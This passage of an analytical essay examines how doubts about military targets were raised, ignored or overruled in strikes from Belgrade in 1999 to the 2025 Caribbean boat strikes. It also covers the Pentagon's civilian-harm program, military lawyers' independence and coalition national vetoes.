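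The arrangement made the crew's bias much more dangerous, because a pilot who doubted the screeners' messages could have done little harm if the ground commander had been able to read them too. But the crew were still responsible for what they said. The pilot could have read out "two children are at the red SUV" in the time it took to paraphrase it, and then added that he hadn't seen the children himself.

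McHale thought that relaying information accurately could have prevented the strike. The controller's question about toddlers suggests that a younger age might have mattered to him. But the ground commander was sure the vehicles were surrounding him, and a report of children would not by itself have shown him that they were harmless. The message that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking directly contradicted his belief, so withholding it may have done more damage than the word "possible".

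Holder argues that the crew and the controller were looking for grounds for a lawful strike, which gave them an incentive to explain away contrary evidence. The rules allowed a strike on people who showed hostile intent, so they looked for weapons, men of fighting age and movements they could call tactical. The controller had said at the start that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". When they saw no weapons, Holder argues, they assumed that the men were hiding them. He does not accuse them of knowingly targeting children. He also notes that McHale praised the controller as "the most mature voice on the radio", although the controller had raised the idea that a 12-year-old could be a combatant.

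Holder acknowledges he is generalizing from a single case. Hindsight also makes the mistake look more obvious than it was. Some officers who watched the video afterwards told The Wall Street Journal that it clearly showed women and probably children, but they already knew who had been in the vehicles. The screeners reported no women before the strike, partly because the camera stayed mostly on the pickup, whose visible passengers were all male.

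Cowan's advice complicates Holder's argument. Cowan too was asking whether a strike would comply with the rules, but he recommended against the airstrike roughly 20 minutes before it happened. Under questioning, he contradicted himself about whether the vehicles posed an imminent threat. However, unlike the ground commander, he had read the screeners' messages himself, and he had not spent the night looking for weapons, as the drone crew had.

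## Objections to strikes in Belgrade, Kunduz, Baghuz and Kabul

The analysts who reported children at Uruzgan could not reach the officer who ordered the strike. In Belgrade in 1999, an intelligence officer who doubted a target reached a military headquarters, but he apparently did not ask anyone there to stop the strike. A gunship crew over Kunduz in 2015 repeatedly questioned a target, but the people who answered could not see it. Complaints about a 2019 strike at Baghuz, in Syria, came after the attack and led to an independent review only after a newspaper published them. In Kabul in 2021, a strike cell followed an aid worker for eight hours before killing him, and the published findings mention no objection. The Pentagon responded to such strikes with a large program to protect civilians, but has since dismantled most of it.

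### The wrong address in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The crew thought they were bombing the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, about 300 meters away. The American diplomat Thomas Pickering presented the official explanation to the Chinese government, in a text titled *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999).

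The CIA had proposed the arms agency as a target and knew its street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but guided bombs need exact coordinates. An intelligence officer in Washington took the addresses of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east and drew parallel lines across the map from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, assuming that parallel streets had matching house numbers. The numbers did not match, and the method led him to the embassy.

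The later checks could not catch this mistake. The no-strike list still had the embassy at its old address across the city. Reviewers at the US European Command checked the target folder against a database that contained the same coordinates, so they could detect a copying error but not that the building was wrong. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, told Congress that senior officers normally assumed a target's location was right. He thought they would have questioned this location if the folder had shown how the officer found it.

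One man questioned the target. *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes him as a midlevel employee on loan to the CIA from another agency. He had no part in choosing the target, but he knew Belgrade and believed that the arms agency was somewhere else. On May 4 he phoned an officer at a NATO command in Naples. He also tried to arrange a meeting inside the CIA, but couldn't get one before he left for two days of training. *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies* (Schmitt, 1999) reports that when he phoned Naples again on May 7, he reached a different officer and learned that the bomber was already on its way.

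Accounts of what the analyst told Naples differ. The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said the analyst had called the building "an appropriate target but maybe not the best target". Bacon also said the officer who took the second call remembered asking whether there was any reason to cancel the strike and being told there was none. The CIA's inspector general concluded that the analyst's concerns had gone unheeded. Pickering blamed missed phone calls and a lack of follow-up, and said the analyst was still checking when the bombs fell.

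If Bacon's version is right, the analyst stopped at the second of the four steps that copilots learn. He said something looked wrong but did not call for a halt. He did not know the building was an embassy, and may have thought he had to identify it before he could ask for a delay. The officer in Naples asked a sensible question, but it left the analyst to justify canceling the strike. If the officer had asked whether anyone had confirmed the address, the correct answer would have been no.

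The two officers probably had time to find out. Dejevsky writes that the second call took place in the morning, and the bombs fell more than five hours later, at 5:46 p.m. Washington time. Waiting a day would also have done little harm.

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. Its director, George Tenet, commended the analyst for "going well beyond the call of duty", according to a CIA statement. The statement is quoted in a World Socialist Web Site article (2000) that is skeptical of the official explanation. The praise was deserved, but it also implies that pursuing a doubt about someone else's target was not part of the analyst's job.

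Hamre suggested that target folders describe how staff located each target, with stricter standards for city office buildings than for large, distinctive sites such as oil refineries. These descriptions would help even a reviewer who had never been to Belgrade, because the weakness of the method was obvious once described. But it is difficult to keep reviewers alert. Hamre knew of no similar mistake among more than 900 targets, and a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct locations has little reason to examine the next one.

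### Questions from the gunship over Kunduz

Taliban fighters captured the Afghan city of Kunduz on September 28, 2015. Early on October 3, a US AC-130U gunship was supporting Afghan troops who planned to retake the Afghan intelligence service's compound in the city. The gunship instead fired 211 shells into a hospital about 400 meters from the compound. Doctors Without Borders, which ran the hospital, counted 42 dead.

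The Special Forces major who authorized the strike was in the governor's compound with his air controller, and neither could see the target. They gave the gunship the right coordinates. But the crew had moved to a distant orbit after what they believed was a missile launch, and at that range the coordinates led their sensors to an open field. The crew searched the area, found a large complex 300 meters away and asked whether that was the target. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (Sisk, 2016) reports that they received confirmation 15 seconds later.

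The crew then watched nine people walk around the complex without weapons, and asked again. Relying on what Afghan troops had told them, the ground team replied that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the people were hostile. This was true of the compound the ground team had in mind, but the crew was asking about the one they could see.

The best chance to find the error came when the gunship returned to its orbit over the city. The television sensor operator re-entered the original coordinates, which this time led him to the correct compound. He told the others that the coordinates did not match the building they had been watching. According to Maclean, the navigator answered "Copy" and the pilot did not respond.

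From then on the crew relied on a description of the target that an Afghan soldier had given to a liaison officer. The officer passed it through an interpreter to the major, whose air controller radioed it to the navigator. The hospital roughly fitted the description. The sensor operator had much more direct evidence, and he was in the same aircraft as the people who would fire. But the reply "Copy" only meant that someone had heard the message. Like Captain Rogers's raised hand on the *Vincennes*, it ended the exchange without settling the doubt.

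Maclean attributes the crew's reaction partly to the fact that they had already identified a building and moved on to other problems, such as what the controller meant by "softening" the target and which ammunition to use. They had also flown together as a complete crew only once in the previous 180 days, so the others had little experience of when to trust the sensor operator's judgment. Maclean's process guardian would have needed to know only that the crew had two candidate buildings and that at least one was wrong, not which one was right.

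In its last request before firing, the crew asked the ground team to confirm that the target was "the T-shaped building". The ground team answered, "You are clear to engage," which gave permission to fire but didn't confirm the building. A more useful message from the crew would have been, "Your coordinates lead to a different building from the one we're watching. Which one do you want?" The ground team could have answered that without seeing either building, because they knew which coordinates they had sent.

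The major heard automatic gunfire and believed that the Afghan convoy was under attack near its objective. The gunship's infrared operator had been tracking the convoy and knew it was nine kilometers away and not under fire. That information might have removed the urgency. Maclean found that the major, the crew and the operations center each had a different picture of the situation without realizing it.

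Other safeguards had already failed. Doctors Without Borders had given US officials the hospital's location, and the hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew could not consult the list because the gunship's data link was down. The air controller could not see the gunship's video because of a battery shortage. The operations center had a surveillance aircraft but was using it to watch a third compound.

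The clearest objection came from the hospital in Kunduz. The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m., and at 2:19 people began telling US officials that it was hitting the hospital. The message passed through several headquarters before the major stopped the attack at 2:38, 19 minutes after the first warning, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. Doctors Without Borders has asked how many warnings Afghan special forces gave the Americans during the attack.

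Investigators identified 16 service members for possible discipline. Commanders removed one officer from command and reprimanded others, but treated the mistakes as unintentional and brought no criminal charges. U.S. Central Command acknowledged that a reprimand can limit an officer's career. Unlike the Navy's treatment of the *Vincennes* officers, these penalties gave later crews a reason to take doubts seriously.

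### Complaints after the strike at Baghuz

On March 18, 2019, US forces carried out an airstrike near Baghuz, in eastern Syria, to support Syrian allies under heavy fire from Islamic State. An initial battle assessment put the dead at around 70, according to Common Dreams (2022). The New York Times reported in November 2021 that dozens of them were civilians. The newspaper also found that someone had flagged the strike as a possible war crime and that people at several levels had concealed it, according to Annie Shiel in Inkstick magazine.

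The complaints received no public answer for more than two and a half years. After the Times article appeared, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin appointed General Michael Garrett to conduct an independent review. Garrett's committee of 20 included four general officers and worked for almost three months, according to the U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022).

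Garrett found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement. He counted four civilians dead and 15 wounded, far fewer than the newspaper had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*. He did find that officers at several levels had broken reporting policy, and that both the first review of the civilian deaths and the later formal investigation had missed their deadlines. Nobody was punished. Austin said he was disappointed with how the military had handled the initial review.

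Someone who claimed to speak for the "worker bees involved" rejected Garrett's description of the delays. "We believe there was no reporting," this person said in a quotation published by Common Dreams. A slow reporting system may only need firmer deadlines, but one that suppresses reports needs a way to bypass the officers responsible. Outsiders can't easily tell which problem occurred because the Pentagon published only a two-page summary of Garrett's conclusions.

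The complaints eventually had a large effect. In January 2022, about two months after ordering the review, Austin told the Pentagon to write a plan for reducing civilian harm. Human Rights Watch (2022) and Just Security connect the plan to press reports about botched strikes. The people who complained about Baghuz may therefore have had more influence than the analyst who phoned Naples or the gunship's sensor operator, but only after the matter became public.

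### Eight hours in Kabul

On August 29, 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. It killed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, along with two other men and seven children. The youngest was two years old, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (2021). Three days earlier, an attack had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence reports warned of another. A strike cell in Qatar watched Ahmadi drive around the city for eight hours and concluded that he was about to attack the airport.

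Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's Inspector General, interviewed 29 people about the strike, 22 of whom had taken part directly. His full report is classified, and the public version, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, is one page long. He found no violation of law and accepted that the people involved had sincerely believed Ahmadi was a threat. He attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns".

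JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that one of the errors was that nobody noticed a child just before the strike. The public page mentions no warning or objection before the launch. Sworn statements the military later released show that analysts did recognize possible civilian casualties in the video, and that several officials knew of this within 20 minutes of the strike.

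The strike cell had more than 60 times as long as Captain Rogers had on the *Vincennes*, but watching for longer can make confirmation bias worse. Suppose a cell begins with a one-in-ten suspicion that a driver is a bomber, then sees him make five stops that an innocent person would be just as likely to make. The suspicion should stay at one in ten. But if the cell treats each stop as twice as likely for a bomber, the odds double five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, and the cell ends the day 78 percent sure that the driver is a bomber.

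The Intercept (2021) took the case as proof that the evidence behind a fatal strike is "often razor thin". General Said was more forgiving, pointing out that his investigators had plenty of time to study the information, while the people carrying out the strike did not. Lack of time is a fair defense of a mistake in the last minutes, such as missing the child, but a weaker defense of the belief that Ahmadi was an attacker, which the cell had most of a day to question.

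General Said's published recommendations covered attacks in cities and under time pressure. He asked for procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias, better sharing of the overall picture during a mission, and a review of how staff check for civilians before they fire. The published wording does not specify the procedures against bias, so either a training course or a person in the strike cell assigned to argue that the driver is innocent would satisfy it. The classified report, which went to operational commanders, may be more specific.

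### Red teams in the 2022 plan

The Pentagon released its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan on August 25, 2022. The plan listed 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be completed by the end of September 2025. ProPublica reports that about 200 people worked on the program, roughly 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which gave military commands expert help.

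The plan's closest thing to a safeguard against confirmation bias was the red team, a group that independently looks for other explanations and tests plans as an enemy or outsider would see them. Red teams were supposed to help prevent mistaken identification of targets, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026). They would work continuously and could also be a set step in the targeting process, which would bring devil's advocacy much closer to individual targets than Israel's office has. In Kabul, a red team could have asked the strike cell what an aid worker's day would look like from the air, then compared the answer with what Ahmadi was doing.

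The Army reopened a school for red teams, which held its first course from August 28 to October 6, 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command, which oversees the most secretive special operations units, developed its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment. Other commands still lacked standard training on bias, and many had little recent experience with airstrikes.

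Under another action, the Joint Staff was supposed to standardize the terms that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty. Such a standard might have clarified what the drone crew meant by "possible" at Uruzgan. The Inspector General concluded that the Joint Staff's work might fall short of the plan's intent. The Joint Staff disputed that conclusion.

By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Much of the evidence for this progress is policies, staff and courses, which show that the military was setting up a way to challenge targets, but not whether a red team ever stopped a strike on the wrong building.

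The program had problems before anyone tried to cut it. Fourteen Pentagon organizations had trouble hiring and training qualified people. The committee in charge did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, with less than a year left. It also relied on the offices' reports on their own progress.

### What remains of the plan

In February 2025, soon after Pete Hegseth became defense secretary, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Center of Excellence. The Army also wanted to abolish the plan. In March, officials told employees that the center and the Pentagon's civilian-harm policy office would close, according to Ismay and Khan in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. By June the Army had folded the center into other offices. *Army Eliminates Office for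 Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reports that one Army official called this streamlining and another called it "strategic sidelining".

The Army stopped paying the red-team instructors and ended work on a database of civilian-harm incidents. The center went from 40 employees in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up the center's assessments. Faster assessments could help investigators get through a backlog, but they would not replace a person who argues against a target before the strike.

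The Inspector General judged that none of the 11 objectives was fully complete when the deadline passed, although the Joint Staff maintained that one was. By April 2026, Hegseth had still not announced a formal decision on the proposals. Offices had received no order to cancel the plan, but uncertainty about its future had led them to stop work on much of it. One official explained that their command did not want to spend money on a program that might soon change.

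Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a civilian-casualty policy and to operate the center. The Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the requirement for the center. A year later, the Inspector General recommended a plan for complying with the law, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that a plan was necessary.

The cuts came before the 2026 war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab. ProPublica also describes a surge in reported civilian casualties in Somalia and Yemen, but US forces carried out many more strikes in both countries, so the rise alone does not show that the cuts made each strike more dangerous. Officials on the Joint Staff and in the combatant commands warned the Inspector General that losing the staff and money would increase the risk to civilians, and that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions and can damage alliances.

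Shortly after taking office, Hegseth asked the country's top commanders about cutting the civilian-protection program. Senior officers advised him to keep it, but he cut it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). By August 2026, the reaction to civilian deaths had made it possible to partly restore the program.

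## Military lawyers in the targeting cell

Military lawyers have a firmer place in targeting than red teams, which were new to most commands and easy to cut. They have vetted American air strikes since the 1991 Gulf War, and federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with the advice they give commanders. But they can't halt an attack, and a commander can consult one and still order a strike that many legal experts consider a crime. On September 2, 2025, for example, an American admiral asked his lawyer about two men clinging to a wrecked boat in the Caribbean, then ordered the attack that killed them.

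### How lawyers got into the room

Army lawyers in the Second World War were "far down the line from the man who pulled the trigger", as one of them put it. In Vietnam, the Air Force locked lawyers out of the rooms where officers made targeting decisions. The geographer Craig Jones interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other personnel with targeting experience, mostly American and Israeli. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, he traces lawyers' growing role in targeting to the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which US troops killed more than 300 civilians. An Army investigation listed poor training in the law of war among the causes. The Pentagon then set up a Law of War Program, and lawyers began helping to draft the rules of engagement.

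After Vietnam, military lawyers often had to tell commanders that the law allowed something they had assumed was illegal. Many veterans blamed legal restrictions for the defeat, and lawyers replied that many of the restrictions had been political and that the law also gave armies rights. During the 1991 Gulf War, lawyers systematically vetted planned air targets for the first time, although a prominent Air Force planner had one lawyer removed from the targeting cell over a "clash of personalities".

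Article 82 of Additional Protocol I (1977) obliges states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level", but defines neither phrase. According to *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a state may put advisers at nearly every level of command, keep them at higher headquarters, or call on them only as needed. The ICRC considers the duty binding on all states under customary international law, including in civil wars.

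The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but it follows the rule in Article 82 that legal advisers be available, when necessary, to advise military commanders. US doctrine goes further. *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?* (Maurer, 2025) quotes the Army's requirement that the legal adviser have "a dedicated seat in the operations center". Article 82 does not require commanders to consult the adviser before a particular strike.

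### Planned targets and sudden ones

For a planned target, the lawyer can read the folder, ask for more intelligence, and suggest a smaller weapon or a different hour. The lawyer also advises on whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Lawyers at the American air operations center in Qatar told Jones that this work was so repetitive it felt like "groundhog day". They were usually confident in the intelligence on planned targets.

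That confidence can be misplaced. A lawyer who had read only the outdated records on the school at Minab would probably have found nothing illegal in bombing it.

For a dynamic target, the lawyer may have only seconds, often has much less information than for a deliberate one, and has to give the conclusion first. At a special operations headquarters in Baghdad during the war against Islamic State, each person who had to approve a strike held a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. The commander authorized the strike once every paddle showed green. Each adviser had to show a color, which was better than the practice on the *Vincennes*, where the crew took silence as agreement. But advisers couldn't explain a doubt with a paddle, and Jones, who described the system, does not report how often anyone showed red.

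Lawyers also miss decisions because they are asleep, at the gym or on the other side of the base. The center in Qatar moved its lawyers' quarters closer to the operations floor for this reason. At Uruzgan, nobody called in the lawyer until more than two hours after the first report of a child. Jones estimates that about 85 percent of targets in the campaign against Islamic State were dynamic, so most strikes could get only a hurried legal review.

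### Why commanders listen

American officers summarize the relationship between commanders and judge advocates (JAGs), who are uniformed lawyers, as "JAGs advise; commanders decide". *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the commander chooses among the lawful options and remains accountable for the choice, whatever the lawyer said.

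Part of the lawyer's influence comes from belonging to a separate profession. A judge advocate serves on a commander's staff but also holds a license to practice law and belongs to a corps with its own leaders. Title 10 of the U.S. Code forbids any officer or employee of the Defense Department to interfere with the independent legal advice that Army lawyers give to commanders. Congress added this protection in 2004, and the other services have similar ones. The law does not require a commander to request the advice, wait for it or follow it.

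Lawyers also review draft orders and write legal annexes to them, so an objection to a planned operation may survive on paper. *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West, 2026) reports that the Air Force's deputy top lawyer wrote forceful memos in 2003 against the torture of detainees. Maurer credits military lawyers with helping to change policy and law on the subject by 2006. A brief spoken objection before a dynamic strike is less likely to have that kind of effect, especially if nobody writes it down.

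The commander's legal risk adds weight to the lawyer's advice. American courts can try service members for war crimes, and a commander who attacked after a clear warning from a lawyer would find it hard to plead an honest mistake. Favorable advice offers what the ICRC calls "a degree of legal security". Commanders therefore have good reason to consult a lawyer, but also some reason to prefer one who will advise that the attack is lawful.

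### Do lawyers prevent strikes or help them happen?

In Jones's interviews, one military lawyer described his advice as having an "almost divine power" to make commanders hesitate. Another called himself "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death". Commanders often asked the lawyers "can we go ahead?", as though the lawyers could grant or refuse permission.

Other lawyers described making it easier to kill. One felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer", because commanders came to him for moral absolution. Another thought his support was vital to getting people to kill on behalf of the state. Jones leans towards this reading. In a passage of his book *The War Lawyers* that Karnavas quotes in *Book Review*, he argues that law has helped to enable, legitimize and sometimes extend military violence. According to another review, Society and Space's *The War Lawyers*, he thinks this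 happens because the law is often indeterminate and lawyers make use of that.

The same legal advice can prevent one attack and enable another. Suppose a commander wants to bomb an office building at noon, and the lawyer warns that the expected deaths would be excessive but that a smaller bomb at midnight would be lawful. Fewer people will probably die at midnight than would have died at noon. But if the commander would otherwise have dropped the idea, the advice has made things worse for whoever is in the building at midnight.

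Interviews can't show what commanders would have done without a lawyer, and people tend to emphasize the importance of their own work. A count of rejected strikes would help, though it would leave out targets that planners never proposed because they expected the lawyer to object.

A lawyer's refusal does not always stop a strike. One lawyer told Jones he had made it "crystal clear" that a strike on a convoy in Afghanistan should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander ignored him, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians. This may be the Uruzgan strike, since the details are so similar. Lawyers who give unwelcome advice are often told to "stay in their lane".

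Israel's army came to rely on lawyers at about the same time as the American army. A former Israeli military lawyer told Jones that having a lawyer in an operational planning meeting was "unheard of" in the 1990s, but that the army now "cannot move without them". Lawyers in both countries reported that commanders wanted a yes-or-no answer.

American guidance stresses that the lawyer doesn't decide. According to an account in Cabinet magazine, Israel responded to accusations of war crimes by publicizing how closely its lawyers oversaw operations, saying they signed off on every preplanned strike. A required signature would give a lawyer more power than an opinion does, because the lawyer could withhold it. It also gives the government something to cite after civilians die. The Israeli claim may not cover dynamic strikes, where the lawyer has the least time and information.

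### The boat strike of September 2, 2025

In September 2025, the Trump administration began attacking boats it accused of smuggling drugs. The first attack hit a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed nine of the eleven people aboard. The other two climbed onto the overturned hull. Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, was directing the operation from Fort Bragg in North Carolina. His staff judge advocate, the command's senior lawyer, was in the room. About 45 minutes later, Bradley ordered another strike, which killed both men.

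*US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the White House confirmed the follow-up strike. A military spokeswoman confirmed to The Intercept that Bradley had told lawmakers he sought his lawyer's advice before deciding (*U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*).

The lawyer's answer is not public. According to an unnamed member of Congress who spoke to The Intercept, Admiral Bradley said in a classified briefing that the lawyer had called the second strike lawful and that there was no dissent in the room after an initial debate. The evidence that nobody objected is therefore a politician's recollection of Bradley's account of his own decision, and the mention of a debate suggests that someone questioned the strike at first. The lawyer may have objected or put her concerns in a memo, but the command refused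 to make her available for an interview.

People who have seen the video or heard Bradley's briefings also disagree with his reading of what the survivors were doing. The men waved their arms, probably at the American aircraft above them. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking said he did not see this as a "two-arm surrender", while the member of Congress thought at least one man had used both arms. The law of war also protects shipwrecked people who are no longer fighting, even if they have not surrendered, and the Pentagon's manual calls attacking them "dishonorable and inhumane".

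A larger dispute is whether the law of war applies at all. The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. A classified Justice Department opinion reportedly treats the drugs as military targets because they earn money for the cartels. Maurer, a former Army lawyer, argues that no such armed conflict exists and that the people on the boat were civilians suspected of a crime. If he is right, both missile strikes were unlawful. Officials told The Intercept that the Justice Department did not sign its opinion until days after the attack.

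A military lawyer may have little freedom to reject the administration's view. An executive order of February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees" of the executive branch. Maurer fears that a lawyer could no longer advise a commander to disobey an order once the president had declared it lawful. The executive order specifically forbids employees to present a contrary view as the position of the United States. That wording might still allow frank advice in private, but an officer would take a career risk by giving it.

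On September 2, the lawyer was in the room, the commander asked for advice, and they had three quarters of an hour. The lawyer therefore had the access to the commander that the analysts at Uruzgan lacked, and more time than the crew of the *Vincennes*, who had only minutes. If the member of Congress is right, the lawyer simply approved the strike. Todd Huntley, a former Navy lawyer who advised special operations forces on drone strikes, doubted that anyone who repeatedly disputed the legality of a long campaign would keep the job. He told The Intercept that a lawyer the commander sees as always saying no would typically get another assignment. The law against interference offers limited protection if the objector can be reassigned.

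US forces appear to have treated later survivors differently. They rescued two men after a strike in October 2025 and sent them home, and they notified the Coast Guard about survivors of strikes in June 2026. One official saw this change as proof that commanders knew the September attack was wrong, though the commanders may also have wanted to avoid another controversy. The campaign continued. POGO's *One Year and 227 Deaths Later, the Public Still Doesn't Have Answers* (2026) reports 227 deaths after a year, and *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports another strike on November 30, 2026.

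Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led the regional command responsible for the campaign, retired in late 2025 with two years left in his term. Just Security's *Can We Do This?* relays reports that he left because his objections to the strikes went unheeded, and that the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs had suggested that commanders ask to retire if they received an unlawful order. An officer who retires avoids carrying out the order but leaves it to a successor who may not object.

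### The removals of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Many reports say he also fired the Navy's, but West writes that an acting successor already held that post after an early retirement. Hegseth said he did not want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". This is a recognizable argument about civilian control, since judge advocates, unlike the president, are not elected. But federal law calls for independent advice from these lawyers, which will always be a roadblock when they conclude that an order is illegal.

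The dismissals did not take a lawyer out of any operations room, because the services' top lawyers advise on personnel, legislation and training, not on strikes. But they lead the corps in which every military lawyer makes a career, and West argues that their removal could lead subordinates to "swallow their objections". This prediction is plausible but would be hard to test, because a frightened lawyer and one who sincerely agrees both say yes. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues argue in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (2026) that commanders also need to be able to raise legal concerns without fear of retaliation. General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, promised the Senate that he would respect military lawyers' independence, free from reprisal, but Hegseth calls them "jagoffs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026).

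The new Army and Air Force lawyers came from the National Guard and hold two-star rank, one star below their predecessors. Congress had raised the posts to three stars in 2008 because two-star lawyers who opposed torture had often been too junior to attend the important meetings. Congress dropped the requirement in 2016, but the services kept the higher rank until 2025.

Hegseth also authorized up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges, equal to about 12 percent of the active-duty total. Others became federal prosecutors in civilian cases. Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, puts the number who moved at roughly 600, while Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, refers to dozens. Supporters in Congress say the transfers serve homeland security, and opponents say they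 take lawyers away from military work.

Hegseth then ordered a "ruthless" review of the military's legal offices in March 2026. He complained that they had grown bloated and kept lawyers from advising commanders in the field, where "seconds and minutes count". He wanted "agile, independent, dead-on legal advice" (Olay, 2026, *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations*). His memo, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), assigns the law of war to uniformed lawyers and most office work to civilian ones. It also requires the services to preserve the lawyers' statutory independence and lets them recommend three-star rank for their top lawyers again.

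Hegseth's review of military lawyers could, in principle, put more of them beside commanders. Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate, agreed that some military lawyers were doing work better suited to civilians and hoped the review would move them closer to operations. Other lawyers interviewed for Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026) distrusted it. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, asked why Hegseth kept sending military lawyers to the Justice Department if he wanted them with the troops. Hegseth's memo gives federal court cases to civilians. An unnamed insider suspected that the aim was to shift decisions to the services' general counsels, who are political appointees. In May, Hegseth appointed a panel for a longer review, which he said would restore trust across the force, according to Defense One (2026).

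The review's stated standard is whether a change makes the military "more lethal". By that measure, a lawyer who stops a strike on the wrong building may get little credit.

Departures continued in July 2026, when Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced that he would retire nearly a year early. He told Rutledge (2026), in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, that the job had kept him apart from his wife for two years. That may be the only reason, and his retirement isn't evidence of a legal dispute.

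In October 2026 news spread that the Air Force's top lawyer, Major General Christopher Eason, had withdrawn 55 years of his office's legal opinions, effective September 1. The official reasons, published in *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions* (Savage, 2026), were that many of the opinions relied on superseded rules, the files were badly organized, and the office had published no new opinions since 2021. The Air Force said lawyers could still use the opinions as "persuasive analytical authority", but told them in an internal message not to cite or rely on them as precedent.

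The opinions mostly dealt with matters such as promotions, discharges and complaints against commanders, so the withdrawal probably has little direct effect on targeting. It could still weaken a junior lawyer in an argument with a colonel, because citing an earlier answer from headquarters is easier than telling a superior "I think you're wrong".

### What Congress has done and might do

A defense law for 2026 requires the secretary to notify Congress within five days of removing a service's top lawyer and to give a reason. This makes a dismissal more visible but doesn't prevent it, and a secretary willing to call such lawyers "roadblocks" in public could easily comply. In June 2026 a House panel rejected limits on using military lawyers in civilian jobs. A bipartisan Senate provision would have a congressional watchdog study how the practice affects readiness and morale, according to *Congress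 wants answers on Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* (Novelly, 2026).

West proposes requiring a secretary to have good cause to dismiss a service's top lawyer, and giving those top lawyers sole control over assignments in their corps. The second change matters more in an operations room because it would stop a commander from replacing a lawyer who keeps objecting. But it would achieve little without the first, since a secretary who could fire the top lawyer at will could still get the subordinate moved. Neither change would require a commander to follow legal advice. An overruled lawyer can report the strike afterwards, as an Air Force lawyer did after Baghuz, and then depends on whistleblower law for protection.

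## National vetoes in coalition air campaigns

An American general can overrule a military lawyer but cannot make Dutch aircraft bomb a target that the Dutch government has refused. This right of refusal is called the red card, and the officer who holds it is harder to overrule than any objector in the earlier cases. The red card did not prevent the deaths of at least 70 civilians in June 2015, when Dutch aircraft struck a bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq.

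### Who holds the card

*Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) describes how red-card teams developed over two decades of air campaigns led by NATO or the United States. A central American headquarters assigns targets to jets from several countries, and each country's team must approve a target before that country's jet attacks it.

The Dutch inquiry into Hawija, by the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), explains how the Dutch red card team worked. In October 2014 the Netherlands sent F-16s to the campaign against Islamic State. It gave the coalition's air commander operational control of them but kept the red card, the right to veto their use in a strike. The commander of the Dutch detachment, at an air base in Jordan, formally held the red card. From December he delegated the job to a Dutch pilot in the coalition's air operations center in Qatar.

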